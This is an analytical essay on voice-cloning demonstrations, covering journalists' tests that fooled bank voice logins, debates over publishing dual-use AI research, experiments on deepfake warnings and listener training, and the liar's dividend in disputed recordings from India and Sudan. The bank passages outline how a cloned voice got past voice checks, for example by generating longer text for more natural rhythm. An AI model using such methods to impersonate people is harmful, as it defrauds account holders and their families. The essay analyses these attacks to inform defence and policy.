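People who try a tool for themselves learn how little skill it takes, which they can't learn from a selected clip. ElevenLabs launched its voice-cloning software with few safeguards. Vice reported in 2023 that users of the message board 4chan quickly made celebrities' voices recite racist and transphobic text, and produced a fake Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs then asked on Twitter which safeguards it should add. The news coverage no doubt taught many people that voices can be copied, but the misuse harmed the people whose voices were cloned.

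When a demonstrator only plays a clip, the audience has to trust that it is typical, and the lesson can go out of date. Someone who heard Lyrebird's clips in 2017 might still expect a fake voice to buzz. Listeners in several experiments could still tell clones from real voices to some extent, so Lyu's claim in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold" is too strong as a general statement. But anyone who listens for a robotic tone will now miss most clones.

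The best-documented tests of institutions concern banks that let customers log in by voice. In 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, recorded about five minutes of his own speech and cloned it with a free ElevenLabs service. He called the automated line of Lloyds Bank in Britain, entered his date of birth and played the clone saying "my voice is my password". The bank's system rejected it several times. He then used the ElevenLabs software to read a longer text, which made the rhythm more natural, and the clone got through, giving him access to his balance and recent transactions.

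Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal cloned her own voice the same year and fooled both her family and her bank's voice check, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023). Shari Vahl of the BBC later used a clone made from a radio interview to get past the voice checks of two British banks, Santander and Halifax. She first used studio speakers, then repeated the test at her kitchen table with an iPad. But when Amanda Hoover of Business Insider tried an AI-generated voice on her own bank, it only "almost worked", according to AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'*.

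The test conditions also matter. Cox knew his own date of birth, but criminals can often find or buy this information. Vahl called from her registered number, so a thief would have needed her unlocked phone. But even a list of transactions can help a criminal. Vahl's programme had interviewed a woman who believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

The banks defended voice login. Lloyds told Cox that it had seen no case of a synthetic voice being used to defraud its customers, and that voice login had greatly reduced telephone banking fraud. Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice login. Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, gave Vahl almost the same answer Lloyds had given Cox, saying that voice login was safer than checks based on what a customer knows.

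These replies are weak evidence that demonstrations change institutions, but they don't show that the banks were wrong. A test shows that an attack is possible but doesn't measure how often criminals use it. A bank may sensibly keep voice login for a while if it stops many thefts by people who know a customer's password and allows only a few by people who can clone a voice. Cox thought that most customers were probably better off with it at the time. That balance changes as cloning becomes easier, and a public test can at least make a bank explain its decision.

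Cox also sent a video of his test to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, which replied that it would hold companies accountable for "shoddy practices". His article was later among several cited in connection with the Senate's banking committee, according to NewsNation's *Bank warns of voice-based AI scams*. A bank test identifies a particular procedure and the company responsible for it, whereas a senator playing a clone of his own voice can show only that some kind of rule may be necessary.

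Hearing a clone of one's own voice makes the danger personal. Nesbitt's clone was part of an awareness campaign by Starling Bank. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presents a demonstration that clones a voice only after the speaker explicitly agrees, so people can try it but can't copy a stranger. But people judge their own recorded voice poorly because it sounds different from the voice they hear when they speak. A fraudster also has to fool the speaker's relatives, not the speaker. Stern's experiment on her family, and Vahl's on colleagues who struggled to tell her from her clone, came closer to the real danger. A daughter could warn her mother in the same way, using a clone of the daughter's voice.

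### Software flaws and human trust

Much of the debate about publication draws on computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often warn its maker first and publish later, reasoning that criminals may find the flaw anyway and that defenders need to know about it. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used the same comparison to argue for openness. Two master's students published their own version of the model to show that holding it back was futile.

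Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the comparison holds. To judge whether publication helps attackers more than defenders, they consider whether each side could use the knowledge and whether it would have obtained it anyway. They also ask whether an effective defence exists and how hard it is to spread.

Software flaws do well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates install it without users having to learn anything. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

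People's trust in voices is harder still to change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a 2019 fraud in which criminals impersonated a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of taking the sound of a voice as strong evidence of identity. The habit is useful, because nearly every call that sounds like someone's daughter is from her. No software update can remove it, and anyone who gave it up entirely would have to question every honest caller.

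They are sceptical of proposals merely to "warn society" about AI-generated text. They argue that adjusting to untrustworthy information is a burden, especially if people come to distrust true information as well. Automatic detection can't easily replace this adjustment on the phone, because it might require monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real people as fake. They tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases.

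Shevlane and Dafoe are concerned with publishing research, which may include code and trained models, so their argument counts more heavily against Lyrebird's plan than against a senator playing a clip, which contains neither. They also set aside benefits unrelated to security, such as giving a voice back to someone who has lost it. A weakness in a bank's voice login is much more like a software flaw than a family's trust in a familiar voice is, because one company controls the login and can change it for every customer. By their criteria, tests of banks are among the demonstrations most likely to help defenders, provided the banks act on the results.

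The contrast also affects how useful a delay is. In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model from the public because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A 2026 OpenAI policy post discusses a "defenders window", a limited period when advanced AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful attacks become widespread. Programmers can use such a period to fix software. If a company holds back a voice model, banks can use the time to change how customers log in, but the delay doesn't help families unless someone tells them what to do.

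### When a warning helps the criminal

The most direct objection to Lyrebird's plan is that it gives more people access to voice cloning as well as making them aware of it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Many telephone scammers probably fit this description once a product is easy to use. They already have scripts, couriers and bank accounts, but could not train a speech model.

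Demonstrators can reply that they don't have to release anything. This helps with two of the hazards that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe, using voice cloning as their main example. A "product hazard" is software that anyone can use for harm, and a "data hazard" is material such as code or trained models that helps people with some technical ability. But a demonstration can still create an "attention hazard", which needs no software. Pointing out that a cloned voice could be used for phishing may give the idea to criminals who had not thought of it.

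Publicity can also help criminals. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that a scammer who wants to try voice cloning may first have to persuade a superior that it is worth the cost, and that an authoritative report would help. Customers learned from Cox's article that a bank's voice check could fail, but criminals could also learn which service had worked and how he had improved the result. A demonstrator can limit what criminals learn by leaving out the settings, though readers then have less reason to believe the test.

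Saying nothing about voice cloning also has drawbacks. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that public concern may be necessary before telephone companies make caller ID harder to fake or technology platforms work on detecting clones. These measures would help even people who never hear a demonstration, and the changes to caller ID would also deprive scammers of another tool.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe an "access ratchet", in which a tool becomes hard to restrict once it is easy to use and criminals know it is profitable. This favours showing a clone before releasing the software, since a company that has only played clips can still decide not to release it. A developer can also choose an option between secrecy and full release, such as admitting only vetted users, publishing a paper without the trained model, or waiting until someone else has released similar technology. Ovadya and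 Whittlestone do not recommend any one of these for every case. The choice matters less for voice cloning now than it did in 2019 because free models are available.

### Marketing and timing

Many demonstrators also have something to sell. Lyrebird had more than 6,000 sign-ups for early access before it would discuss prices. OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine described partners using it to translate videos, teach children and restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. In 2026 the detection company Reality Defender helped a Business Insider reporter build an AI agent with a cloned voice to do the reporter's job, according to AI Foundation's *I Built an Agent to Do My Job* (2026).

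Commercial motives have probably led to more demonstrations, and they don't make those demonstrations false, but they can affect which results the public hears. Companies that sell clones have reason to play their best clips, and companies that sell detection benefit from alarm. In the Business Insider experiment, the agent was too stilted for real interviews and hung up on the reporter's boss. Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, said its agreeableness seemed more fake than its voice. The failure showed that a good voice does not guarantee a convincing conversation. Audiences need to hear about such failures, including the rejected attempts that Cox reported, to judge how worried they should be.

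A different complaint is that demonstrations come too late. In *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argues that people had already experienced the dangers of voice impersonation by the time OpenAI previewed its model. She wants such technology to be assessed independently, with the same rules for cautious companies and for those moving faster. OpenAI's preview gave little advance warning, since ElevenLabs had been selling cloned voices for more than a year. OpenAI could answer that many officials and bank managers had still never heard a good clone.

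An earlier demonstration, made while few people know about cloning, would teach the public the most, but it would also teach criminals the most. The copies may also be poor, as Lyrebird's were. Once the copies are convincing and the tools are cheap, criminals learn little from publicity, but defenders may not learn much either. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that sounding the alarm is redundant when a technology has a single, obvious misuse, and impersonation is the obvious misuse of a cloned voice.

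However, people do not all learn about voice cloning at once. Nine years after Lyrebird's statement, experts at the Senate hearing where Del Mastro testified were still calling for public education. Another demonstration may protect some people who have never heard of voice cloning, or have heard only old and clumsy examples. But people who know about it may still pay because they recognise their daughter's voice. They need a way to check who is calling, such as asking for the family safe word that the professor in Arshad's article recommends.

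## What warnings and training do to listeners' judgement

The case for demonstrating voice cloning assumes that people who know about it are harder to deceive. A warning could make them better at telling real recordings from fakes (higher sensitivity, or d′), or it could only make them doubt both more (blanket scepticism). To detect blanket scepticism, researchers have to test people on real recordings as well as fakes, and many do not.

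Most experiments on warnings also use video. Gohsen and colleagues found only 12 papers that measured how well people distinguish real from fake audio, with or without a warning.

### A warning above a political video

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments from 2020. In one, 1,396 Americans watched an actor, posing as a politician, promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video, and half saw a deepfake with the same words, in which software had replaced the actor's face with a computer-generated version of it.

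Half of each group also saw a message above the clip. It began, "WARNING: Computer scientists are increasingly concerned about 'DeepFake' videos", and said that a computer can now convincingly make people "appear to say things they've never said". The message did not say that the clip itself was fake.

At the end, participants rated how far they agreed that a computer had faked the video, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Among those who saw the deepfake, the warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points, from −0.4 to 0.1, and the share who thought the clip was fake rose from 24.2% to 35.4%. The warning also raised the average rating for the real video, by 0.73 points. Had the researchers shown only the deepfake, the warning would have looked modestly successful. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the warning did not clearly make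 people worse at telling real from fake, but it did not make them better either.

The dropout rate was 4.9% in the group that saw the real video without a warning, compared with 1.8% in the other three groups combined. Ternovski and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their confidence intervals as if the missing answers had been as unfavourable as possible.

Viewers have little basis for judging a clip of an unknown politician proposing an odd policy, so the researchers repeated the test with a real clip of Mitt Romney. In the clip, from a 2002 debate, Romney was a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts and promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". The 1,925 participants in this analysis all knew that he was a Republican, so the position should have surprised them. The same warning raised belief that the clip was fake by 0.26 points, and the share who thought it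 was fake rose from 24.2% to 34.6%.

The warning also changed what people believed about Romney. The share who marked it as true that he had ever supported women's access to abortion was 14.1 percentage points lower among people who had seen the warning. When participants listed three facts about him in their own words, the share who described him as pro-choice was 3.1 points lower in the warned group. The warning had led some people to reject a fact they had just heard from Romney himself. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not make a fake Romney video, so this experiment measures only the damage to belief in a real one.

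These results apply only loosely to demonstrations of voice cloning. Ternovski and colleagues tested video, and their deepfake altered the face, so participants had no cloned voice to detect. Their warning was a few lines of text, with no example of a fake. It appeared directly above the clip, which may have suggested that something was wrong with that clip. In ordinary life, months might pass between reading about deepfakes and hearing a suspicious recording. The effect could fade in that time, or news coverage could strengthen it. The researchers caution against concluding that every way of informing people about deepfakes would have this effect.

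### Looking for the fake

A more specific warning does not seem to solve the problem. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and everyone else mistook at least one real video for a deepfake. Picking one video at random would be right 20% of the time, although the comparison is rough because participants could choose several.

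Lewis et al. also found that, without a warning, people who had watched a deepfake were no more likely to notice something out of the ordinary (32.9%) than people who had watched only real videos (34.1%). When people were warned, they suspected real videos as well as deepfakes.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, compared a general warning with one about the particular video. In their most complete experiment, 275 Americans learned about a fictional local official, John Carter. Most then watched a secretly filmed conversation in a bar in which he appeared to admit taking a bribe, either in a real video of an actor or in a face-swapped version. A control group saw the real video with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words.

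The general warning was to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The specific warning was that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", which was false for participants who then saw the real video. Participants rated on a scale from −3 to 3 whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was fake.

| Warning | Carter guilty (fake video) | Carter guilty (real video) | Video is fake (fake video) | Video is fake (real video) |
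|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

Unlike the warning in the Romney experiment, the general warning did not make people more likely to call the video fake. It did make them less sure that Carter was guilty, lowering their rating by 1.41 points after the fake video and by 0.69 after the real one. But a test of whether the warnings worked differently on real and fake videos found no significant difference, and each group had only about 40 people, so the larger drop after the fake video is only weak evidence that people had become somewhat more discerning.

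Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because they may make people cynical about all video. Their experiment only weakly supports such firm advice. A general warning weakened belief in a real confession, as Ternovski and colleagues would have predicted, but the experiment does not show whether it weakened belief in the fake one more.

### Still swayed by a known fake

The specific warning convinced most people that the video was fake, yet they still rated Carter as more guilty (0.62) than the control group did (−0.29). In an earlier experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky with the same script, 52 people said the video was fake after seeing the specific warning and the deepfake. More than half of them still gave its content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty, compared with one in eight in the control group, which had not heard the confession.

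A further experiment used a British sample and a fictional vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. Among participants who saw the deepfake, 87.5% of those given no warning believed the confession because of the video, and 56% of those given a specific warning still did.

Some of this may come from the task itself. Carter exists only in the story, and participants who had to judge his guilt had almost no other evidence. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, even if they accepted that the footage was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

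Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave people more information. Their 1,250 British participants read a briefing of about 400 words on a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a local politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake made people less likely to blame him, but they still blamed him more than those who had read only the briefing. Clark and Lewandowsky also co-wrote this paper, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

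The witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Spearing and colleagues expected British participants to find the Indian-accented witness less credible, but the participants judged her more credible and less likely to be fake. The researchers suggest that flaws in an AI voice may be easier to hear in a familiar accent. If so, people may be worse at noticing clones of speakers from outside their own community.

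Labels also affect how people respond to still images, at least somewhat. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested various labels on misleading AI images with 7,579 Americans, and every label reduced belief in the claims that came with the images. All of the images were fake, so the result doesn't show whether labels help people tell real from fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which fact-checks also failed to undo all of the harm to a politician's reputation.

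Knowing that a recording is fake therefore seems to remove only part of its influence. This problem is separate from detection, and it matters more for political fakes than for fraud. A mother who knows that the voice on the phone is a clone will not hand over $15,000, however upsetting the story, but a voter who knows that an embarrassing recording is fake may still think a little less of the candidate.

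### Training the ear

Teaching people which flaws to listen for should, in principle, help them tell fake audio from real instead of just alarming them. Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024), in *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, tried this with students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The training covered five cues chosen by experts in spoken language: odd pitch, misplaced pauses, the small burst of air in sounds such as "p" and "t", audible breathing, and overall sound quality. It took 15 to 20 minutes and included practice clips. Other classes read a short article about deepfakes instead.

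The students judged 20 clips, 16 of them fake, a month before the lesson and again a month after it. The long gap strengthens the experiment, since a public warning also has to work weeks later. About 100 trained students improved by one percentage point overall, which was not significant, and they did not improve on the fakes. The 32 students who had only read the article improved by four points, which was significant, mostly because they correctly identified more of the real clips.

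The trained students did answer "unsure" slightly less often, which Bhalli and colleagues call promising. But what they did with their earlier doubts is less encouraging. When they returned to fake clips that had left them unsure before the training, they called 85% of them fake. They correctly recognised only about 20% of the real clips that had left them unsure. If they called all the other real clips fake, this corresponds to

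$$d'\approx z(0.85)-z(0.80)\approx 1.04-0.84=0.20$$

so on these clips they had mostly exchanged "unsure" for "fake". Bhalli and colleagues conclude that the training may have made students more sceptical. They don't give the same breakdown for the students who read the article, however, so some of the change might have happened without the training. They also assigned whole classes instead of individuals, and three classes are a small comparison group.

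*Warning*, the study by Mai, Bray and colleagues, found that examples improved detection only slightly. *Toward Transdisciplinary Approaches to Audio Deepfake Discernment* (2024) reports that pilot training in similar cues increased students' certainty in spotting deepfakes. Greater certainty could do harm if accuracy does not improve with it. A listener who has learned that breathing is a sign of real speech may trust a clone more if it includes breathing sounds, as current clones can. Any list of audible flaws will also go out of date as developers fix them.

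In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave listeners examples instead of rules. Thirty native speakers of Mandarin judged 297 sentences as human or AI. They then listened for about 12 minutes to stories in the same voices, each labelled "human" or "AI", before judging 297 new sentences. The AI voices were clones of the three human speakers, made with free software. Half the clones came from a version of the software fine-tuned on the speaker's recordings.

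Sensitivity to the fine-tuned clones rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and to the rougher clones from 0.51 to 0.76. The overall improvement fell just short of statistical significance, and some of it could have come from practice because there was no untrained group. Response bias changed clearly, with listeners becoming more inclined to answer "AI". Yang and colleagues suggest that listeners may have learned from the training that two thirds of the voices were AI, or may have noticed subtle acoustic differences and become more cautious about assuming that a voice was human.

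The researchers used recordings of brain activity to help choose between these explanations. They reasoned that if listeners had learned only the proportions, their brains should not respond differently to human and AI speech. They found no significant differences between the responses before the training, but afterwards they found differences at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds, which suggests that the proportions were not the whole cause. They infer that the brain had begun to register something that listeners could not yet use, and that better training might help. That is possible, but until listeners can use the difference, it does not protect them from phone scams.

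Training has had mixed results with other media. *Warning* reviews several attempts. In one, neither telling people about the dangers of deepfake videos nor paying them for correct answers improved their accuracy. In another, lessons on visible flaws did help. In a third, participants who were given examples of fake faces and descriptions of their typical errors recognised more fakes but also rejected more real photographs.

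Feedback may be more useful. Players of the online game that Müller and Choong analysed learned the answer after every clip and improved by a few percentage points. Listeners in *Warning* got no feedback and did no better at the end of the test than at the beginning. A bank could give its staff practice with feedback, but a public demonstration usually lasts a minute or two and contains one example.

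### Playing people a fake

No published experiment seems to have tested the demonstrators' claim directly. A direct test would involve playing people a cloned voice as a warning, waiting, and then comparing how they and an unwarned group respond to real and fake voices that they have no reason to suspect. Three experiments each cover part of this.

*Warning* comes closest to testing the premise that hearing a fake teaches people more than reading or thinking about one. Before the test, the researchers randomly chose half of their 529 listeners to hear five clips labelled as fake. The other half wrote down possible uses of synthetic speech and whether it would be good or bad for society. The experiment is a fair test, though a small one, because everyone had thought about the technology but only half had heard it.

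The examples raised accuracy by 3.8 points, on a scale that also took listeners' confidence into account. The area under the curve, $A$, is better for distinguishing discernment from suspicion, because it measures how well listeners' ratings separate real from fake clips at every possible threshold. Among people who judged one clip at a time, $A$ rose from 73.8% to 75.5%. In the simple model of signal detection, $d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(A)$, so $d'$ rose from about 0.90 to 0.98. For a listener like the players of the 2026 game, this gain would mean catching two or three more fakes in every hundred without doubting any more real clips.

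So the examples apparently made listeners only very slightly better at telling real clips from fakes, and under favourable conditions. The test followed immediately, and listeners knew it contained fakes. All the clips in each language used one woman's voice, and the fakes came from one older program, so the lesson was probably easy to apply. Someone who hears a clone of a senator has to apply it to a different voice, made by different software, perhaps years later.

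Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) studied in *After Deception* what happens when people learn that they have been fooled, as Senator Blumenthal's audience did. They gave 951 Germans a real or fake piece of news as audio, video or 360-degree video, and then revealed which it was. People who learned that their item was fake found media in general less credible afterwards, while those who had received real news did not. The format made little difference. The reveal also affected people's confidence that they could tell real from fake, even when their own item had been real.

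This is good evidence that a demonstration with audio can change attitudes. But Weikmann and colleagues mainly measured credibility and confidence, so the results don't show whether people became better judges. Lower trust in media is consistent with blanket scepticism, but people who trust media less might also check more carefully.

Ternovski and colleagues cite an experiment on BuzzFeed's fake Obama video for its conclusion that deepfakes increase uncertainty. Researchers showed 2,005 people in Britain either the full video, in which Jordan Peele reveals the trick, or a clip that ended before the reveal. They then asked whether Obama had ever insulted Trump in those words. About 17% of those who saw the full video said yes, a share no lower than among those who saw only a clip. The reveal did reduce the share who answered "don't know", from about 36% to 27.5%. Some people may have been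 thinking of what Obama might say in private, and the experiment had no comparison group that watched no video. Even so, a well-made demonstration apparently failed to persuade about one in six viewers that Obama had not said those words.

### When doubt pays

Blanket scepticism is not always a mistake. Whether it helps depends on how common fakes are and on what each kind of error costs. If $b$ is the base rate, the chance that a clip is fake once a listener has judged it to be fake is

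$$P(\text{fake}\mid\text{judged fake})=\frac{bH}{bH+(1-b)F}$$

The table uses the hit rate (0.712) and false-alarm rate (0.359) that Müller and Choong found.

| Base rate | Chance of a fake if the clip sounds fake | Chance of a fake if the clip sounds real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 66% | 31% |

When these listeners judge a clip to be fake, the odds that it is fake roughly double, whatever they were before. A warning that only increases suspicion weakens that evidence. If it led them to catch 90% of fakes but also doubt 64% of real clips, a judgement of "fake" would multiply the odds by only 1.4.

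What a listener should do also depends on the stakes. Let $M$ be the loss from believing a fake message and $D$ the cost of doubting a real one. If $p$ is the chance that the message is fake, believing it costs $pM$ on average and doubting it costs $(1-p)D$. Doubt therefore pays when

$$pM>(1-p)D,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{D}{M+D}$$

This assumes that doubting a fake avoids the whole loss.

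Suppose a mother receives a request for $15,000, as Sharon Brightwell did, and that hanging up and calling her daughter would cost $20 worth of time and worry if the story were true. She should make the call if more than 20/15,020 of such requests are fake, which is about 0.13%, or one in 750. If the voice sounds real to her, and she can tell real voices from fake ones as well as the players in the game, the threshold rises to about one in 340. Nobody has measured how many urgent requests for secret cash are fake, but the share is almost certainly much higher than that.

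A mother may well be better than the players at recognising a clone of her daughter, since Lavan and colleagues note that a clone may be less convincing to people who know the voice well. But if one such request in ten were fake, she would need to catch about 99% of clones before it was reasonable to skip the check when a voice convinced her.

Suspicion that justifies a phone call to check may not justify refusing to pay. If the daughter really is in jail and her mother simply hangs up, the harm might be equivalent to $5,000, which raises the threshold to 25%.

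A voter who hears a damaging recording of a politician could end up voting for the wrong candidate by believing a fake or by disbelieving a real recording, so it is reasonable to treat the two errors as equally serious. She then has reason to dismiss a recording only if it is more than 50% likely to be fake. If she detects fakes as well as the players in the game, a recording that sounds fake to her passes this threshold only if more than about a third of damaging recordings of politicians are fake. If 10% are fake, she will be wrong 82% of the time when she dismisses a recording because it sounds fake.

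A voter can't phone the politician to check a recording, but she could suspend judgement until journalists have examined it. That is easy a month before an election but may be impossible two days before one, as in Slovakia. An anonymous leak on the eve of a vote is also more likely to be fake than a televised debate, so it deserves more suspicion. A warning that taught people this difference could improve their decisions even if they got no better at recognising fake audio by ear.

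Most of the experiments on warnings tested political videos or public accusations. None of them measured whether a warning makes people call back before sending money. A warning could do that without teaching anyone how a clone sounds, because almost any suspicion justifies a quick call. With political recordings, however, unfocused suspicion leads voters to disbelieve true information, as it did in the Romney case, and makes it easier for a politician to deny a real recording.

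## Dismissing real recordings as fake

When the public doubts every recording, people caught on a real one can more easily dismiss it as fake. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) called this benefit the liar's dividend and argued that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. Their argument is an objection to public demonstrations of voice cloning, because the better these teach people about deepfakes, the more believable false denials become. In 2019 this was a prediction, and Chesney and Citron had no data on whether such denials worked.

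### From awareness to denial

Once people know that software can copy a voice, a politician recorded saying something damaging can blame AI without explaining the words or naming a forger. Listeners who can't check the recording become unsure whether he said the words. That doubt may be enough to protect him, since his supporters now have a reason to stay with him and editors may hold the story back. But any of these steps can fail. Other people may have heard the conversation, or voters may not believe him.

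*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability. Suppose a recording has passed whatever check a voter relies on, such as a detection program with hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$. If she believes that a share $b$ of such recordings are fake, the remaining chance that this one is fake is

$$\frac{b(1-H)}{b(1-H)+(1-b)(1-F)}$$

When a recording is real, a politician can exploit the doubt that remains after a detection program has passed it as genuine. Suppose the program catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real recordings. A listener who thinks one recording in ten is fake should still see a 1.2% chance that a recording the program passes is fake. If she thinks half are fake, that chance rises to 9.5%. Because the result depends on how common she believes fakes are and not on the true rate, publicity about deepfakes can increase her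 doubt even while forgeries remain rare.

The formula leaves out the denial, which is also evidence. Suppose every politician targeted by a forgery calls it fake, and half of those caught on a real recording do the same. A voter who put the chance of a fake at 10% should raise it to 18% when she hears the denial. If everyone caught on a real recording also calls it fake, she should stay at 10%, because a denial is then equally likely whether the recording is real or fake. Liars who overuse the excuse therefore make it worthless, even for politicians who are telling the truth.

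### Scandals in print and on video

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested such denials in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, but 3,467 watched a clip of about ten seconds.

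Some participants then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false or, if they had watched a video, as a deepfake. The researchers modelled these statements on real ones. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another attacked the politician's opponents and appealed to supporters. In four of the experiments, a control group read no statement. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

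The table shows how much the statements raised this combined measure, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used both formats. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Politician's statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
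| Opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

When participants read a text report in 2021, the statements cut the share who said they would not support the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even participants from the opposing party became less opposed. The statements were much less effective against video. Only one worked, just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably running high.

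Between the 2021 and 2022 experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfake software fell from 22% to 8%. The statement about uncertainty still had no clear effect against video, though it should have begun to work if awareness alone made denials more believable. The comparison is rough because the participants came from different survey companies. The wording also differed between formats. After a video, the politician had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, while after a text report the politician only had to say that the story was untrue.

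It is also unclear whether the statements worked by creating doubt. In one experiment, participants answered whether the politician had "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. In three others, with a vaguer question, support rose without a significant fall in belief. Some participants may instead like a politician who fights back.

A politician facing a scandal may gain as much from a plain denial as from blaming misinformation. In an experiment with 2,996 people, blaming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. So the experiments show that lying about a scandal can win support, but not that deepfakes have made such lies more effective. In another experiment, a fact-check removed the politician's small gain.

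None of the experiments tested audio alone, which Schiff and colleagues leave as an open question. Audio lets people hear the words for themselves, as video does, but it doesn't show the speaker's face, and a muffled leak is easier to doubt than a clear clip. I would guess that the result for audio falls somewhere between those for text and video. The experiments also ended before convincing voice clones were widely on sale, so even the reassuring result for video may be out of date.

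### Three disputed recordings

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led India's ruling party, the BJP, in the state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording. In it the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording "machine-generated". On 25 April Annamalai released a clearer 56-second clip, in which Thiagarajan seemed to disparage his party and praise the BJP. Thiagarajan replied that a "blackmail gang" was releasing fabricated audio, according to The South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023).

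Three teams of analysts examined both clips for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). All three judged the 56-second clip authentic or probably authentic, but they disagreed about the shorter one. Reality Defender thought it very likely fake, partly because several words were garbled, while another detection company, DeepMedia, found it too noisy to judge. Researchers at the University of Naples compared it with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches and found that the beginning matched his voice but the rest matched less well, possibly because of the noise.

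Thiagarajan was therefore probably wrong about the longer clip, but he may have been right about the shorter one. A politician who faces one forgery and one real recording can use the forgery to discredit both. One argument that the longer clip is real is also weaker now than it was in 2023. DeepMedia's chief executive said that text-to-speech could hardly produce English with that southern Indian accent so well. Whether the denial helped Thiagarajan is unclear. He was no longer finance minister when Rest of World published the results, but the article does not connect this with the recordings.

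Sometimes the public, rather than the speaker, questions a recording. In May 2023, soon after war broke out in Sudan, a Twitter account belonging to Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, posted an audio message. Amid rumours that he was dead, users suspected that AI had produced the voice. A forensic analysis arranged by the human rights organisation Witness found the recording very likely authentic.

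The rumour of Dagalo's death survived. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports that included 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour. Just over 47% of them distrusted the video or were unsure about it. Army supporters had campaigned for the story, and many others who had suffered in the war may have wanted it to be true.

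That July another Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, tried to benefit from the same doubts. A leaked recording had caught him and two other men discussing the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Ardol blamed AI and said it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". Investigators found the recording authentic.

Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters pointed to overlapping voices, inside jokes and a GPS device talking in the background, which they thought AI could not fake. Others cited Ardol's reputation, and one told him he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking. The most-liked replies to an unpopular politician will mostly come from his critics, so the 1.9% is weak evidence of what his supporters believed.

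Mohamed also classified replies to a post containing an AI-generated recording of the army's commander. Most of those commenters were distrustful too, but only about a tenth of their reasons involved AI. More often they distrusted the journalist who posted the recording. If people judge a recording mostly by its source and their own loyalties, a denial like Ardol's should work better for a popular leader than it did for him.

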